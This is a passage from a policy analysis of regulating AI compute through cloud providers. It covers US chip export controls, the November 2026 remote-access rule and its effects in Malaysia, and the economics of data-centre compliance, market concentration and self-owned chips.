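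This rule was much broader than the plan in *Governing Through the Cloud*, since it covered even a foreigner renting a single ordinary server. It was also narrower, because it did not cover American customers, who were training many of the largest models. Critics said the identity checks would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud companies' sales abroad.

Commerce had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day. California came closer to checking domestic customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify anyone who rented enough computing to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, passed a year later, regulates developers but not cluster operators.

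The second federal attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, mainly regulated chip sales. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), expanded export controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of some closed models. According to National Law Review, exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as small amounts of computing. The rule also gave cloud companies a list of warning signs to look for in customers that train large models.

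The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let the agency vet foreign data centres in advance so that chips reached them quickly and reliably. The Diffusion Rule would have extended this by creating one kind of approval for use worldwide and another for a single country. In a shortage, a guaranteed supply of chips is a valuable reward for data-centre operators that check their customers properly.

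Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the rule that followed, describes protests from industry and American allies at the time.

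Some controls stayed in place. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports June 2026 guidance that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any foreign country. A January 2026 rule also attached customer checks to some chip licences (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer had to screen its remote users, and the applicant had to list any who were from China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

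The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s for a site in a third country such as Malaysia could therefore rent them from the site's owner.

### How the remote-access rule works

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close that gap, and it took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the rule narrows the old position on renting but does not abandon it. It regulates the chips in the data centre instead of the rental itself.

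Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

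Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $18 million at $2.74 per chip per hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs a cluster about 80 times larger, since 760 H100s would take well over a decade to finish it. The November rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

Several details make the rule broader than a simple limit on one building:

- Linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one, count together. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company are over the threshold.
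- The rule covers changes of use. An owner who bought chips for permitted customers needs a licence before moving them to restricted ones above the threshold, even if someone else handled the original export.
- American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an owner can't escape the rule by not asking. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership.

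BIS can impose this on a data centre in another country because the United States also claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The November rule keeps that worldwide claim, although it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Someone then has to establish what a customer is running, and providers find that kind of judgement difficult. The obvious method is to ask the customer to declare it. A provider could check the declaration against power and network data, though probably not with much confidence.

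A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them, which Stan says it must do monthly.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. After that they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so some operators may face trouble over deals they thought were allowed.

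The November rule has cloud providers check identities and refuse service, two of the four jobs described in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Both depend on where a customer's owners are, so the rule doesn't cover a dangerous model that an American or British company trains. It also doesn't require anyone to report a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because BIS will have to enforce it.

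### The first weeks

The early effects are clearest in Malaysia because its data-centre boom depends partly on Chinese customers. The country attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The new rule threatens projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI firms. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a local report that shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% on 17 November. AI-related shares were falling around the world that month, but a drop of that size in one day was probably mostly due to the rule.

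The Malaysian government mostly cooperated. Its trade minister told data centre operators to comply with the American chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later the government advised them not to host or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. One of the seven is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

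On 12 November, four days before the rule came out, Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). American suspicion about Megaspeed had been enough to prompt it. Heim and colleagues had suggested that the United States and its allies could give other countries access to chips only if they supervised their data centres, and something close to that seems to be happening without a treaty. Under the November rule, Commerce may also impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

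Identity checks are difficult when the customer is an intermediary, because the data centre's owner sees the intermediary's name on the contract and has to find out who is behind it. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre boom.

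China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

The rule may also have lowered rents for everyone else. SemiAnalysis says export rules had taken capacity from foreign customers by November. Owners need new tenants for that capacity, which is enough for about 144,000 GB300s, and more could become available before the February deadline. But restricted customers have fewer places to rent and will probably have to pay more, which gives some owners a reason to break the rule.

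### Supervising a few large owners

Regulating AI through cloud providers looks practical largely because only a handful of companies can supply a cluster for frontier training. A regulator could know each of them well, whereas bank supervisors have to deal with thousands of institutions.

Concentration also makes it hard for a developer to hide a large run by dividing it among providers. Heim and colleagues point out that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer trying to stay below it at every provider would need more than ten providers with very large clusters. Connecting those clusters over long distances would also slow training a lot.

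The argument works only if the government keeps raising the threshold. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes 5.4 million chip-days. The computing that OpenAI used in December 2025 could have done this in about three days if all of it had gone into one run. A fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary projects at the large developers.

A few very large companies are also good at resisting regulation. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have affected the whole industry, after companies protested, though allied governments objected too. The November rule lets Amazon or Microsoft send chips to their own sites in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud has to apply for one. That difference might reflect lobbying, or a sensible view that American companies are easier to inspect and punish. We can't tell from the rule's text which mattered more.

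Large clouds also have reasons to protect their biggest customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, would lose money both as investors and as suppliers if a regulator stopped one of Anthropic's training runs. Where a provider and a developer have such close ties, Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps limits on the partnerships.

Regulation can also make the market more concentrated. Suppose that checking customers properly costs a provider $2 million a year, whatever its size. An owner of 1,000 chips would pay 23 cents per GPU-hour, while an owner of 100,000 would pay about a fifth of a cent. The small owner's cost would nearly equal the 24 cents an hour that a cloud might earn on a five-year B200 contract. Heim and colleagues expected their plan to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to the largest clusters.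 The November threshold is too low for that reasoning to apply.

### What high rents do to compliance

Providers could easily afford to check their customers at the rents of autumn 2026. An owner renting out 10,000 B200s at $9.52 an hour each, with the chips idle 30% of the time, would have earned about $310 million a year above the cost of ownership. A $2 million compliance programme would have taken less than 1% of that. On the five-year contract, the same programme would take almost 10% of the owner's $21 million profit.

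High rents also raise the question of how much an owner could make by ignoring the rules. What matters here is the difference between the rent that a restricted customer offers, *r*_b, and what the chips would otherwise earn, *r*_a. If the owner has *N* chips, rents them for *H* hours and expects to get caught with probability *p*, a penalty of *F* deters it when

$$p\,F > N\,H\,(r_b - r_a)$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 B200s for a year, with invented rents and a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

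| Market | Restricted customer offers | Chips would otherwise earn | Gain from breaking the rule | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortage | $11.00 | $9.00 from a lawful tenant | $175 million | $880 million |
| Glut | $5.00 | $0.60 in saved running costs | $385 million | $1.9 billion |

Breaking the rule is more profitable in the glut, even though rents are much lower, because the owner has no lawful customer to rent to instead. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. If the transaction is the purchase of 10,000 B200s at $62,500 each, the maximum fine is $1.25 billion, which would be enough to deter violations in the shortage but not in the glut. People who break the law deliberately can also go to prison, which probably deters managers more than a fine on their company does.

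Owners also stand to lose their future supply of chips. This threat is strongest when chips are scarce and rent for far more than they cost to own, because an owner cut off by Nvidia would lose those earnings for years. The threat is weak when rents only cover the cost of ownership. Both effects suggest that the November rule will be harder to enforce if rents keep falling in 2027, when new neoclouds will be looking for tenants to cover their loans.

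The rule makes the problem somewhat worse. It drives restricted customers out of most data centres, and the few owners who will still take them can charge more. A regulator can offset this by raising the chance of detection, for example by hiring more inspectors. In the glut described above, raising the chance from one in five to one in two would cut the penalty needed from $1.9 billion to about $770 million.

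Lenders may also help, since they already examine a neocloud's customers before lending. A lender whose loan depends on the chips has good reason to worry about a rental that could bring export penalties. But the owners who most need a restricted customer's money are probably the ones banks won't lend to.

### Customers that can't easily leave

A cloud provider can more easily enforce rules on a customer that would find it hard to switch, because the provider knows the customer's payment history and staff, and the customer has more reason to fear losing service. Customers in the British cloud market rarely change provider, so a rule enforced through Amazon and Microsoft would have applied to mostly the same customers from year to year.

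Most of those customers rent few GPUs, so the rules are not aimed at them. Frontier developers are less tied to any one supplier, and some suppliers depend heavily on them, as SpaceX does on Anthropic. A provider in that position would be reluctant to suspend its best customer on suspicion and would probably want a clear government order first.

Long contracts could lead to disputes over who pays when a regulator stops a job. If the government ordered Amazon to suspend Anthropic's service, for example, the two companies could disagree about whether Anthropic still owed its minimum payments. A law that used cloud companies as enforcers would need to settle this in advance.

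Lock-in also makes mistakes more damaging. If a false alarm cut off service, a startup with all its data at one cloud could fail within weeks, while a customer with two providers would only be inconvenienced. Heim and colleagues propose that regulators offer an appeal process, and suggest milder steps such as slowing a job down during an investigation.

Competition regulators are trying to make it easier to switch clouds. European rules that will let customers move data continuously between clouds should help ordinary businesses, but they also make it simpler for a customer to split its work among several providers, none of which sees all of it. Providers could share information, but telling rivals about customers' workloads could break competition law. Heim and colleagues suggest a system that lets providers exchange only the necessary facts. Sending the records to a regulator would be simpler,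 although a foreign customer's government might object. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

### Developers with their own chips

Rules that apply only when one company rents computing to another would not cover about half of frontier computing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division run mostly on chips that their companies own. Together they used about 52% of the computing that Epoch AI attributed to the five largest American developers in December 2025. The share outside such rules could grow, since Anthropic is starting to lease whole data centres that partners build and run for it.

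Heim and colleagues saw this problem and argued that the same duties should apply to computing that a company supplies to itself. The duties would be less effective there because a company like Google would be checking its own training run, and both sides of the company would gain if the model succeeded. The government would need its own inspectors, or rules that protect employees who report violations.

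New entrants are a smaller problem for frontier training, because few can build a large enough cluster. They matter more for the November rule, which starts to apply at about 760 H100s. Many neoclouds that size have few staff and urgently need tenants. Marketplaces add another difficulty, because the owner of a machine may never deal with the person using it.

Governments could place some of the duties on the chip makers. Nvidia sells to clouds, neoclouds, governments and developers, so its sales records cover owners that a cloud rule would miss. The American rules already work partly this way, since exporters have to know where their chips are going. But Nvidia sees little of what customers do with its chips after the sale, and it earns more when it sells to more customers.

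Heim and colleagues also discuss a chip registry, which would record each sale or transfer of an advanced chip. A registry would help with neoclouds and resellers, but it would miss most of Google's TPUs because they never change hands. To include Google, the largest owner of advanced chips, it would have to record chips when the factory delivers them.

The 2023 executive order offered a simpler remedy by requiring any company that owned a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and size, whether or not it rented out the chips. Outsiders could partly check these reports with satellite images, because a site that large is hard to hide.
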